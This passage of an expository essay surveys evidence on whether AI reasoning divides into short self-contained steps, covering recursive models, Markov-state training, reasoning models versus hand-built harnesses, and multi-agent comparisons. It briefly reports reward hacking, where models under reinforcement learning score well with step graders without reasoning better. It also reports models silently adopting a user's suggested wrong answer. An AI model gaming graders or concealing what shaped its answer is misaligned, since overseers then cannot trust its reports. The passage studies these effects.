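3. If the head was at cell 37, the model asks for the machine's state and the symbol under the head at time 999,999. It looks up both in the table and returns the symbol that the machine wrote.

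Each of these questions leads to others about time 999,998, and so on back to time 0, when the tape holds only the input. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, and a cell number has at most about as many. Each context therefore holds the input, a few such numbers and a few returned answers. In general, the context's length is n + O(log t), where n is the length of the input and t is the time in the question. If the machine ran for twice as long, each number would need only one more digit.

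A person could answer any of these questions from the input, the table and the answers to its sub-questions, without knowing what the machine was computing or why anyone had asked. In that sense, every computation divides into short, self-contained steps.

This method requires enormous computational resources. The contexts can be nested about as deep as the number of steps, so a million-step computation could have about a million contexts waiting at once. The model also recomputes the same answers many times, because the position of the head, the state and the contents of the cells all depend on one another at every earlier time. The proof's bound on the number of calls grows as 4^T for a computation of T steps. When T is 2^20, the bound has more than 600,000 digits. Storing each answer for reuse would reduce the work to a number of steps exponential in S, like the original computation, but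 the basic model doesn't include storage. Stored answers would also preserve, outside the contexts, much of the history that the contexts leave out.

Mistakes could also accumulate. If each call had one chance in 10,000 of going wrong and nothing caught the errors, an answer that depended on a million calls would almost never be right. Yang and colleagues point out that an equally long chain of thought carries the same risk. They add that deleting a copy's working keeps its false starts out of the rest of the computation, but any wrong answer the copy returns still gets through.

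The construction also doesn't help a model that struggles with long inputs. If the answer is one sentence in a thousand-page document, the model has to find that sentence and read it in one of its calls. This is why the theorem requires S to be at least as large as the input.

The theorem proves the existence version of the short-step assumption only in its nearly trivial form, since a supervisor would find questions about cell 37 no more meaningful than a clerk's sums. It doesn't help with the discovery version, because someone must have the program before the model can ask about its cells. The construction's overhead is also a reason to doubt the competition version.

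### Logic puzzles and a small game of Go

Yang and colleagues also trained recursive models on two tasks that divide more naturally. One is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to determine whether any choice of true or false for a set of variables meets a list of conditions. In one of their puzzles, the model must determine whether five scientists can each join or not join a project so that all of the conditions hold. The model assumes that Alice joins and calls a copy of itself to work out the rest. If the copy returns "No", the model assumes instead that Alice doesn't join.

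They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on traces of this procedure, using only easy and medium puzzles. Tested on 100 puzzles of each difficulty, it got 98% of the easy ones, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones right. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model given only a prompt, scored 88%, 65% and 51%, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison shows that a small model can learn to search recursively, but not how much of the benefit came from fresh contexts and how much from training on search traces. Every copy also saw the original puzzle as well as its own subproblem, so the steps were short but not self-contained in Ought's sense.

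The experiment on Go was better controlled. On a 4×4 board, an exact solver worked out which player could force a win and recorded its search. Yang and colleagues then trained the same small transformer on the same searches in three formats. The plain format kept the whole search in one text. PENCIL, an earlier method, also used one text but erased each finished part except its result. The recursive format gave each board position its own context.

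| | Plain chain of thought | PENCIL | Recursive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every token of the search right | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| The same, on longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right winner, by any route | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Right winner, by a valid search | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

All three versions usually named the right winner, so the recursive model's main advantage was in carrying out the search correctly. That advantage was largest on searches longer than any in training. On the longer searches, the recursive traces averaged 9,876 tokens in total, compared with 6,956 for the plain ones, though each token took less compute to produce because the model had much less text in its context.

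Go suits this method unusually well. Apart from a rule about repeated positions, which the solver's records also tracked, the board contains everything needed to judge who is winning. The solver had also already found the right subproblems, so the model didn't have to discover the boundaries between steps. The result is good evidence that isolated steps can compete when those boundaries are clear.

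### What a model learns when it sees less

Theorems about expressive power show what a transformer could do with the right weights, but not whether training will find those weights. Several results suggest that training can find them more easily when each step depends on only a little information.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, asked why chain of thought helps at all, since thinking brings in no new data. Their explanation is that experience is local. An encyclopedia's page on France names its capital, and the page on Paris describes the city's climate, but few pages give the climate of France's capital in those terms. A model that writes "Paris" first can use two links it has seen often in place of one it has hardly seen. If A tells us about C only through B, then

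P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. Prystawski and colleagues proved that this helps in a simple case. When variables form a chain and the model sees only neighbouring pairs in training, going through the variables in between gives a less biased estimate for distant pairs than answering directly.

They tested the idea on small transformers and artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, where some pairs of variables never appeared together in the training data. When the training samples came from small neighbourhoods of the network, models estimated the relationships within those pairs much better if they first wrote down values for other variables. The models did about as well when they chose those variables themselves as when the experimenters chose the ideal ones. When each sample covered nearly the whole network, the extra steps made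 little difference. A model that answered directly needed over three times as much training to match the locally trained models that reasoned, even though it, unlike them, had seen the relevant pairs together.

This account favours short steps because the chain's benefit comes from steps that each connect a few closely related things. But the models selected each step with the whole chain in context, and a network of yes-or-no variables has none of the abstract ideas that people use to solve hard problems.

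Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, studied what a model should carry from one step to the next. A Markov state is a description of the present that includes everything from the past that matters for the future. In chess, the position on the board is nearly a Markov state, so the list of moves that led to it is mostly unnecessary. Their simplest example is a combination lock with ten stages and two buttons, where a wrong press sends the player back to the start. A small network that saw the current stage learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while a network that saw only the list of past presses hadn't opened the lock after 800,000.

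They then used reinforcement learning to train language models on Sudoku, Sokoban (a box-pushing game), and Futoshiki (a number puzzle with inequality signs). These are the average success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| What the model saw before each move | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first board and all moves since | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Every board and move so far | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
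| The current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Seeing the current board made the biggest difference, but deleting the history helped as well. Yuan and Xie's theory gives a reason. For a task of H moves, they bounded how far the best model found in training falls short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ H·ε_opt + H·√C·ε_stat + 2H³·ε_P.

ε_opt is the error from imperfect optimisation, ε_stat is the error in judging how good each move is, and ε_P is the chance of predicting the next board wrongly. C measures how much more often the best player reaches a situation than the learner does. For a learner that works from move histories, the bound doesn't include the last term, but C can grow exponentially with H. With four possible moves at each of 50 turns there are about 10^30 histories, and the learner has to have tried something close to the right one. Many histories lead to the same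 board, so C can be far smaller for a learner that works from boards. Its bound includes the last term, but that term grows only as the cube of H. These are upper bounds, so the difference between them doesn't by itself prove a difference in performance, but it fits the experiments.

The models in these experiments wrote only their next move, with no chain of thought, and a separate model predicted the resulting board. Yuan and Xie imposed this rule because models that could reason freely tended to write out future boards. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how reasoning models would perform, since an ordinary chain of thought may already contain the state that the move-history model lacked. It is better evidence that a good state carried from step to step can replace a history without loss. In a puzzle, that state is already defined, but a model working on an open question has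 to decide what to keep.

A model that can find everything it needs in a long context may still learn misleading patterns from the rest. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model was given the full trace of the calculation, and the other only the current subproblem. They proved that the model with the full trace loses almost nothing in principle, because a slightly larger transformer can pick out the current subproblem and ignore the rest. With enough data, both models were almost perfect on new expressions like those in training.

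The two models' accuracy diverged on longer calculations. When traces were 1.25 to 1.5 times the longest in training, the model with isolated contexts was right 99.3% of the time and the model with the full trace 24.5%. Beyond five times the training length, the figures were 76.4% and 9.7%, where guessing a digit would give about 10%.

Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts to find out what had gone wrong. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer during training, but not in the test. The model with the full trace got 7.0% of test answers right and gave the planted value in 92.7% of cases. The model with isolated contexts did not have that value in its context at the point where it could have used the shortcut, and it got 87.3% right.

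Their theorem about shortcuts assumes a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its training data. If some rule that uses the whole trace is simpler than every rule that uses only the subproblem, this learner's answer to a subproblem will sometimes depend on the text around it. The learner can solve the subproblem inside a familiar trace and fail when the same subproblem appears alone. Losing information improved the model's performance here, although critics of multi-agent systems object to dividing work among separate contexts on the grounds that it can only lose information.

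All of this depends on an assumption that Yang and colleagues built into their task, which is that the right answer to a subproblem depends only on the subproblem. This is true of arithmetic, but it was false for some of the claims that Ought's judges had to assess from short quotations. Hiding the surrounding text from a model removes useful cues as well as misleading ones, and a designer who doesn't yet understand a problem can't reliably tell which kind a passage contains.

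## How trained reasoning models fared against hand-built pipelines

In 2023, about a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued publicly about how language models would get better at hard tasks. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, agreed that careful prompting could help a model think, but did not count this as factored cognition. Habryka knew of no task where factored cognition beat good prompting, except tasks contrived to favour it, and expected developers to rely instead on end-to-end training, which rewards a model for its results on whole tasks and leaves it to find its own way of working.

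Christiano thought that chains of thought, simple decompositions and tool use already mattered a lot, and that more elaborate systems added only a little. Christiano expected those systems to become important soon if the trend continued, and gave a 50% chance that decomposition with hidden context would obviously help about as much as chain of thought did. Christiano expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference, and predicted that models trained this way would still break tasks into pieces that people could understand.

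Another participant predicted that, for many tasks, someone would put together a passable arrangement of model calls before any trained model did the job well, because running a model many times costs far less than training a better one. That forecast fits much of what followed. The participant's example was Voyager, a program that played Minecraft by prompting a language model in several different roles. Habryka agreed that it was a good example, but guessed that a company like OpenAI would mostly use reinforcement learning to solve the same problem.

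### Rewarding the final answer

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its errors, break complex tasks into manageable parts and try another approach when one failed. The paper doesn't specify what OpenAI rewarded. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

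DeepSeek began with a version called R1-Zero, which it trained without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its own chain of thought. A program checked whether the final answer was right, or ran the model's code against a set of tests, and gave the answer a reward r. (The model also earned a reward for marking where its reasoning began and ended.) DeepSeek then scored each answer against the other 15:

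A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If four of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Without grading individual steps, training makes the whole text of a high-scoring answer more likely, including its false starts, and the whole text of a low-scoring one less likely.

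R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds with 512 answers in each, or more than five million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer during training, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. At round 8,200 DeepSeek raised the maximum length from about 33,000 tokens to 66,000, and both accuracy and average length jumped. The model also started to check its work and explore alternatives more often, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

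This result counts against Christiano's prediction that end-to-end training would make little difference. The other prediction, about pieces that people can understand, held up better, but R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in several stages, starting with thousands of readable examples and adding a reward for staying in one language. That reward made the model slightly less accurate.

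DeepSeek had also tried to work with smaller units. One approach was to train a second model to grade each step, but DeepSeek decided against this for R1 because a model under heavy reinforcement learning tends to find ways to score well with such a grader without reasoning better, and because retraining the grader takes a lot of computation. In its first report on R1, in January 2025, DeepSeek added that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also tried tree search, in which a program explored different continuations of a partly written answer, much as a chess program explores moves. There are far more ways to continue a text than a chess game, so DeepSeek limited the number of continuations, but the search then got stuck on mediocre answers. The model meant to judge partial answers was also hard to train.

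DeepSeek cautioned that these failures did not show the approaches could never work. The failures were also in grading steps, which is a different problem from reasoning in steps. They therefore weaken the case for the step-by-step supervision Ought wanted more than they weaken the short-step assumption.

R1-Zero's jump from 15.6% to 77.9% measures the effect of training, because it compares the model with its earlier self and not with a pipeline. The scoring formula also doesn't require an answer to be one continuous text. A developer could run a pipeline 16 times on the same question and use the same scoring formula to train the model in every call, including the calls that decide how to split the question. The hand-built pipelines that were compared with reasoning models received no comparable training.

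### A programming contest with and without a designed strategy

OpenAI made a more direct comparison in competitive programming, where contestants write programs that must pass hidden tests within time and memory limits. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, its researchers trained o1 further on programming problems and built a procedure around the resulting model, o1-ioi. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes the procedure.

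1. The researchers divided each problem into the subtasks that the contest scores separately, and wrote a version of the problem for each subtask with the information about the others removed.
2. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. The model also wrote generators for random test inputs, along with checks that the inputs were valid. The procedure ran every program on these inputs and grouped together programs that always gave the same outputs.
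4. It ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and with penalties for failed tests, then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that human contestants had.

OpenAI later ran an early version of its next model, o3, on the same problems. It gave o3 each whole problem in one prompt, sampled about 1,000 programs and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. The table also includes ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests.

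| Model and strategy | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points out of 600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 1,673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi without the designed strategy | 1,807 | 156 (50 programs picked at random) |
| o1-ioi with the designed strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 without it | 2,724 | 395.64 |

The hand-built strategy added 407 points to o1-ioi's Codeforces rating, three times the gain from the extra programming training that turned o1 into o1-ioi. Most of the 407 points came from rejecting programs that failed the public example tests. But o3 gained even more without the strategy, and it had learned to do part of the strategy's work itself. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct and compared the two programs' outputs.

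Habryka expected this pattern, but it provides little evidence about short steps. The subtasks of an olympiad problem are mostly easier versions of the whole problem, for instance with smaller inputs, and o1-ioi did not combine solutions to parts into a solution to the whole. Each of its 10,000 attempts was a chain of thought by a reasoning model, and the hand-built part of the system mainly chose among finished attempts.

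OpenAI had also trained o3 with much more computation than o1, and the version tested on the IOI problems was trained on more recent data than the one with the Codeforces rating. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of dropping the strategy from the effect of using a better model, or show whether o3 would have scored higher with the strategy. A later result suggests that such strategies still helped other reasoning models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 contest with a freely downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b, by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking the groups.

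### From formal proofs to ordinary language

A similar change occurred at the International Mathematical Olympiad within a year. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal languages that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with proofs written in ordinary language.

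This result is not simply another win for one long chain of thought over a system of small steps. AlphaProof did work in small steps. At each one, a neural network received the current state of the formal proof, meaning the available facts and the remaining goals, and proposed the next move. This input is close to a Markov state, and it was enough to solve some of the hardest problems that school students face. But DeepMind had trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning on a very large number of formal problems, so it was not a hand-built pipeline around an untrained model. It is the best example from these years of a system that combined short steps with serious training.

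The 2025 systems did better and needed no translation, but they also had another year of work on base models and training behind them, and the two contests had different problems. The change still shows that developers no longer needed a formal language to get reliable long proofs, which removed one of the main practical reasons for working in such small steps.

### Unpublished research problems

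By 2026 language models had moved on to research mathematics, and the First Proof project gave the cleanest public comparison of single queries with designed systems. Mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems themselves, gave each up to 24 hours without human help, and had about 30 experts referee the anonymised proofs.

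One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received each problem once with a request for a complete and rigorous proof. The others were harnesses built by academic teams. A harness is a program that calls publicly available models many times. ProofCouncil, by a team mostly from ETH Zurich, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both used GPT-5.5 Pro as their main model. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

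ProofCouncil did best. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) count six problems that it solved with at most minor revisions. They leave out a seventh, on which timeouts had stopped their system from submitting anything, and count four for the single query on the remaining nine. Figures that First Proof (2026) published in October imply seven and five, so the gap is two problems by either count. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem, against $12 for the single query. The UCLA harness cost $4,799 in total, about 50% more than ProofCouncil, but did no better. Momus had technical faults during its run.

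So a hand-designed system beat a single query to the model it was built on. But ProofCouncil doesn't divide a problem into short, self-contained steps. It works in rounds:

- **Author.** GPT-5.5 Pro writes or revises a complete proof. It keeps the proof, its research notes and its references in three files.
- **Critic.** Another run of the same model reads all the files and looks for gaps. It normally remembers earlier rounds, but every third round ProofCouncil replaces it with a fresh critic.
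- **Helpers.** The author can put a specific question to a council of three models, or ask a separate agent to run a computation. These helpers also receive all the author's files.

A proof counts as finished only if the author considers it ready and a critic with no memory of earlier rounds accepts it. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, also generates, checks and revises solutions. In systems like these, each call is a long piece of reasoning about the whole problem. They show that one pass through one context isn't always the best use of a model, but not that the passes could be short or that a worker could succeed without seeing the whole problem.

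A critic can check a proof better without the history of earlier rounds. On one of the ten problems, a critic with that history accepted a version of the proof seven times. Fresh critics rejected it every time, and the referees agreed that it was incomplete. The long history apparently made the first critic too ready to accept the argument, much as the full trace misled the small transformers in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

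A critic that reads a proof fresh can still miss a serious gap. On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim nobody had proved and the cited papers didn't support. Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 Pro the submission alone. The model partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions, and it identified the full extent of the gap only after it was given the human solution. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI proofs tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and the hardest ones only briefly. This is a problem for any scheme that checks an argument piece by piece, because most pieces will look excellent.

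The computing agent's record bears on whether anyone can find good subquestions. The agent was most useful when the author already had a concrete claim that someone could check independently, and it found several such claims to be false. It was less useful when the author needed a better overall strategy. So the work did contain self-contained questions, but they came out of long attempts at the whole problem.

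### Four months later

In October 2026, First Proof's third round tested five systems on new problems. The counts of correct solutions below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and the information about the models comes from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

| System | Models it called | Correct out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
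| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one query per problem | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil kept its two-problem lead over the single query, but it cost $1,888 in total, compared with $36 for the query. MerLean could call the same model as the single query and solved three fewer problems, so a harness can also make a good model do worse. Siege submitted only five solutions. This round gave negative scores for wrong answers, which rewarded systems for leaving a problem blank when unsure.

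The new model with a plain prompt solved as many problems in October as ProofCouncil had in June by First Proof's count, at about 1% of the cost. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, the pattern is similar to the one in competitive programming, where a designed system improves the current model's results and the next model does about as well without it. But designers can build on the next model too, and the best result in both rounds came from a harness.

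The survey also points out that the October costs don't isolate the effect of a harness, since the systems differed in their models and tools as well as their organisation. ProofCouncil could call a stronger version of GPT-6 Astra and models from other companies. Its budget would also have paid for about 50 single queries on every problem. Someone would then have had to pick out the correct proofs, but a simple way of doing that might have closed the gap. Only a comparison at equal cost could settle this. A single query also may not be a single chain of thought, because a company can run several chains in parallel and return the best answer.

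### The unit distance proof

The clearest success for a model working without a harness came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best previously known arrangements, based on square grids, gave a number that grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

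OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics, built a program around it to search through proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem. It was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues write in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

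The companion paper quotes part of the model's chain of thought. The model had noted that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations, but that the equations might have enormous degree. It then considered whether the enormous degree was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and decided to look at number fields, the systems of numbers that such equations generate. The enormous degree had seemed to be an obstacle, but it became the central idea of the proof. A worker told only to remove that obstacle might never have looked for counterexamples there.

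Alon and colleagues organise their simplified version of the proof around two lemmas. The first shows that a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, produces an arrangement of points in the plane with many unit distances if it has enough points whose coordinates all have size 1. The second shows how to find many numbers of size 1 in number fields. The proof also needs an infinite sequence of suitable number fields, which follows from theorems of the 1960s that specialists use widely. A number theorist could prove the second lemma without knowing about the unit distance problem.

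For this problem, the existence version of the short-step assumption holds up well, because people could divide the proof into meaningful, fairly short pieces. The discovery version does worse, because nobody had posed the right pieces in 80 years. That may not be a failure of decomposition, since most experts seem to have believed the conjecture and so had little reason to divide up the search for a counterexample.

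OpenAI repeated the approach on a much larger scale in October. It gave an internal model about 4,000 mathematical problems and released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, with solutions to, or significant progress on, hundreds of open problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis was among the few exceptions. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a few weeks earlier had needed a large swarm of agents. Even a single agent doesn't always work in one unbroken context, since many agents shorten their history as they go.

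These results are strong evidence that a single model can do difficult mathematics without anyone breaking the problem down for it, but they don't include a comparison with a hand-built pipeline.

### A task where splitting helped

Habryka had asked in 2023 for an uncontrived task where decomposition beats good prompting. By November 2026, formal verification was a reasonable candidate. It involves translating a mathematical proof into a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes a harness that breaks a research-level proof into a structure of smaller statements, works on them in parallel and records what has succeeded. With GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the harness outperformed direct generation and general-purpose coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code. It produced faithful formal versions for roughly 57% to 62% of one benchmark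 in theoretical computer science, and proved 83% of the problems in part of another benchmark on its first attempt. It also completed the formal verification of three results from OpenAI's October collection.

Some of the harness's advantage may have come from features other than splitting, such as its memory of earlier proofs. But the task suits short steps unusually well. A formal lemma includes all its assumptions, and the computer rejects a wrong proof of it regardless of who wrote it or what they knew about the rest of the argument. There is also usually an existing proof to use as a guide for dividing the argument.

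## One long context against many separate calls at equal cost

Most questions don't divide as cleanly as a formal proof. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) measured how much accuracy a language model loses when it has to answer the parts of an ordinary question without seeing the whole. The experiment nearly repeated Ought's work, with a model in place of the people.

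The experiment used a chat model with the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four standard datasets. For example, a question about whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore splits into two questions about dates. The model wrote its own sub-questions after seeing 14 worked examples. In one format, it wrote and answered them in a single context. In another, it answered each one in a fresh context, then used the collected answers to choose a final answer.

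| | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a planted error | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing the reasoning as sub-questions barely lowered accuracy. Nearly all of the loss came from answering them in isolation, which lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The model scored 79.7% without any written reasoning, so isolation removed about 60% of the gain from chain of thought. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that couldn't be answered without the original question, got no useful answer, and repeated it.

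In return, decomposition made the written reasoning a better guide to how the model reached its answer. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the model working in a single context often adopted it without mentioning the suggestion. Separate calls given only a sub-question didn't include the suggestion, so it had much less influence. The results from planted errors are more ambiguous, because an answer that depends on every written step is easier to audit, but a mistake in any step is also more likely to make it wrong.

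Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not train the model to split questions, and they did not hold computation equal across the formats. Their figures therefore show only how much isolation reduced the performance of one prompted model in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

### Equal thinking budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave each system the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before its final answer. It tested Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue collections and required a model to link several facts.

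Two of the five multi-agent designs divided the question. In the sequential design, a planner wrote an ordered list of steps, a worker did each step and passed on a message, and a final call combined the results. In the parallel design, workers did separate subtasks at the same time. In the other three designs, several workers received the whole question and either debated it, took different roles, or answered independently and let a judge choose. These are the average accuracies over all four models and both collections.

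| Limit on thinking tokens | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One context | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential steps | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With only 100 tokens, no system could reason usefully. With 10,000 tokens, the designs that gave every worker the whole question scored within a point of the single context, while the two that divided it scored about three and four points lower. The loss therefore seems to come from dividing the question, not from using several workers. The loss also varied a lot between models. The DeepSeek model got 41.7% of MuSiQue questions right in one context and 32.7% in sequential steps, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well either way on FRAMES.

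Tran and Kiela compared the reasoning behind answers that only one of the two systems got right. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 MuSiQue questions correctly only when it worked in a single context, and 72 only when it worked in sequential steps. The sequential workers wrote about twice as much and considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates. This sometimes led them to an answer the single context had missed. More often they drifted away from the question, and in 23 cases they found the right answer but didn't give it as their final answer.

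This is good evidence against the competition version of the short-step assumption for questions of this kind. But the questions don't need very long reasoning, since accuracy hardly rose beyond 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. The pipelines also relied on prompts alone, so this comparison, like the earlier ones, doesn't test reasoning models against trained pipelines.

### Why a message can't beat its source

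Tran and Kiela also gave a theoretical reason to expect the single context to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single context, and M a message that a worker writes from C. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't create any. Anything a worker could do with the message, a worker with the whole context could also do, by writing the same message and ignoring the rest.

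The argument is sound for a reader who makes perfect use of everything in the context, but no model does. If it applied directly to real models, it would also imply that a chain of thought can't help, since a chain of thought adds no information to the question. In practice, it helps a great deal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, draws the same distinction between information and computation. When all workers start from the same text, their messages can't add information, but writing them still applies more computation to that text. Only an experiment can show whether this works better than a longer chain or more samples.

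Tran and Kiela corrupted the text they gave to Qwen3 to test what happens when a model can't use its context well. The single context still did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential design did clearly better at 70%. Masking 70% of the tokens had a similar effect. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is much closer to the clutter in a real long context, the single context stayed ahead at every level they tried.

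Many published claims for multi-agent systems come from comparisons with a single quick answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found that multi-agent systems averaged 4.2 points below single-agent baselines that used repeated samples or a matched budget. The choice of baseline can reverse a result. In data from Choi and colleagues, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, which is better than the 67.0% average for one answer but worse than the 74.7% for a vote among the five agents' opening answers, before any debate. Debaters usually all see the whole question, so results like this are weak evidence about short steps.

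"Equal cost" also depends on what researchers count as cost. Lee, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics*, compared one agent with a team of specialist agents on questions about stock and deliveries. With a reasoning model, the single agent was slightly more accurate, but it used about four times as many input tokens because its prompt contained the instructions for every specialist's job.

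### When small errors multiply

A question that links four facts gives a model few chances to go wrong. Suppose instead that a task has N steps, that each one fails independently with probability p, and that nothing catches the mistakes. The whole task then succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^N.

If each step independently has a 0.0001 probability of failing, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a task of 10,000 steps about 37% of the time. For a task of 1,000,000 steps, the probability of success is about 4 × 10^−44.

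Since this applies equally to one long trace and to separate calls, splitting the task helps only if it makes each step more reliable or errors easier to catch.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, gave reasoning models puzzles that need long, exact solutions. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

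Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time with five disks (31 moves), but almost never with eight (255 moves). Other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, also almost never solved it beyond some size. As the puzzle approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, although most of their 64,000-token limit was still unused. They did no better when the prompt included an algorithm that solves the puzzle.

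A constant error rate per move can't explain such a sudden fall, so the rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles. If "almost every time" means 95% of attempts at 31 moves, a constant rate would still give about 66% success at 255 moves. The positions of the errors also suggest that the rate rose, since Claude's first mistake came after about 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with 12 disks.

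### The dispute over the puzzles

Critics blamed the test. Alex Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, argued that an evaluation should distinguish the ability to reason from the ability to type out the answer. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about eight tokens, so a complete list of moves for 13 or more disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens.

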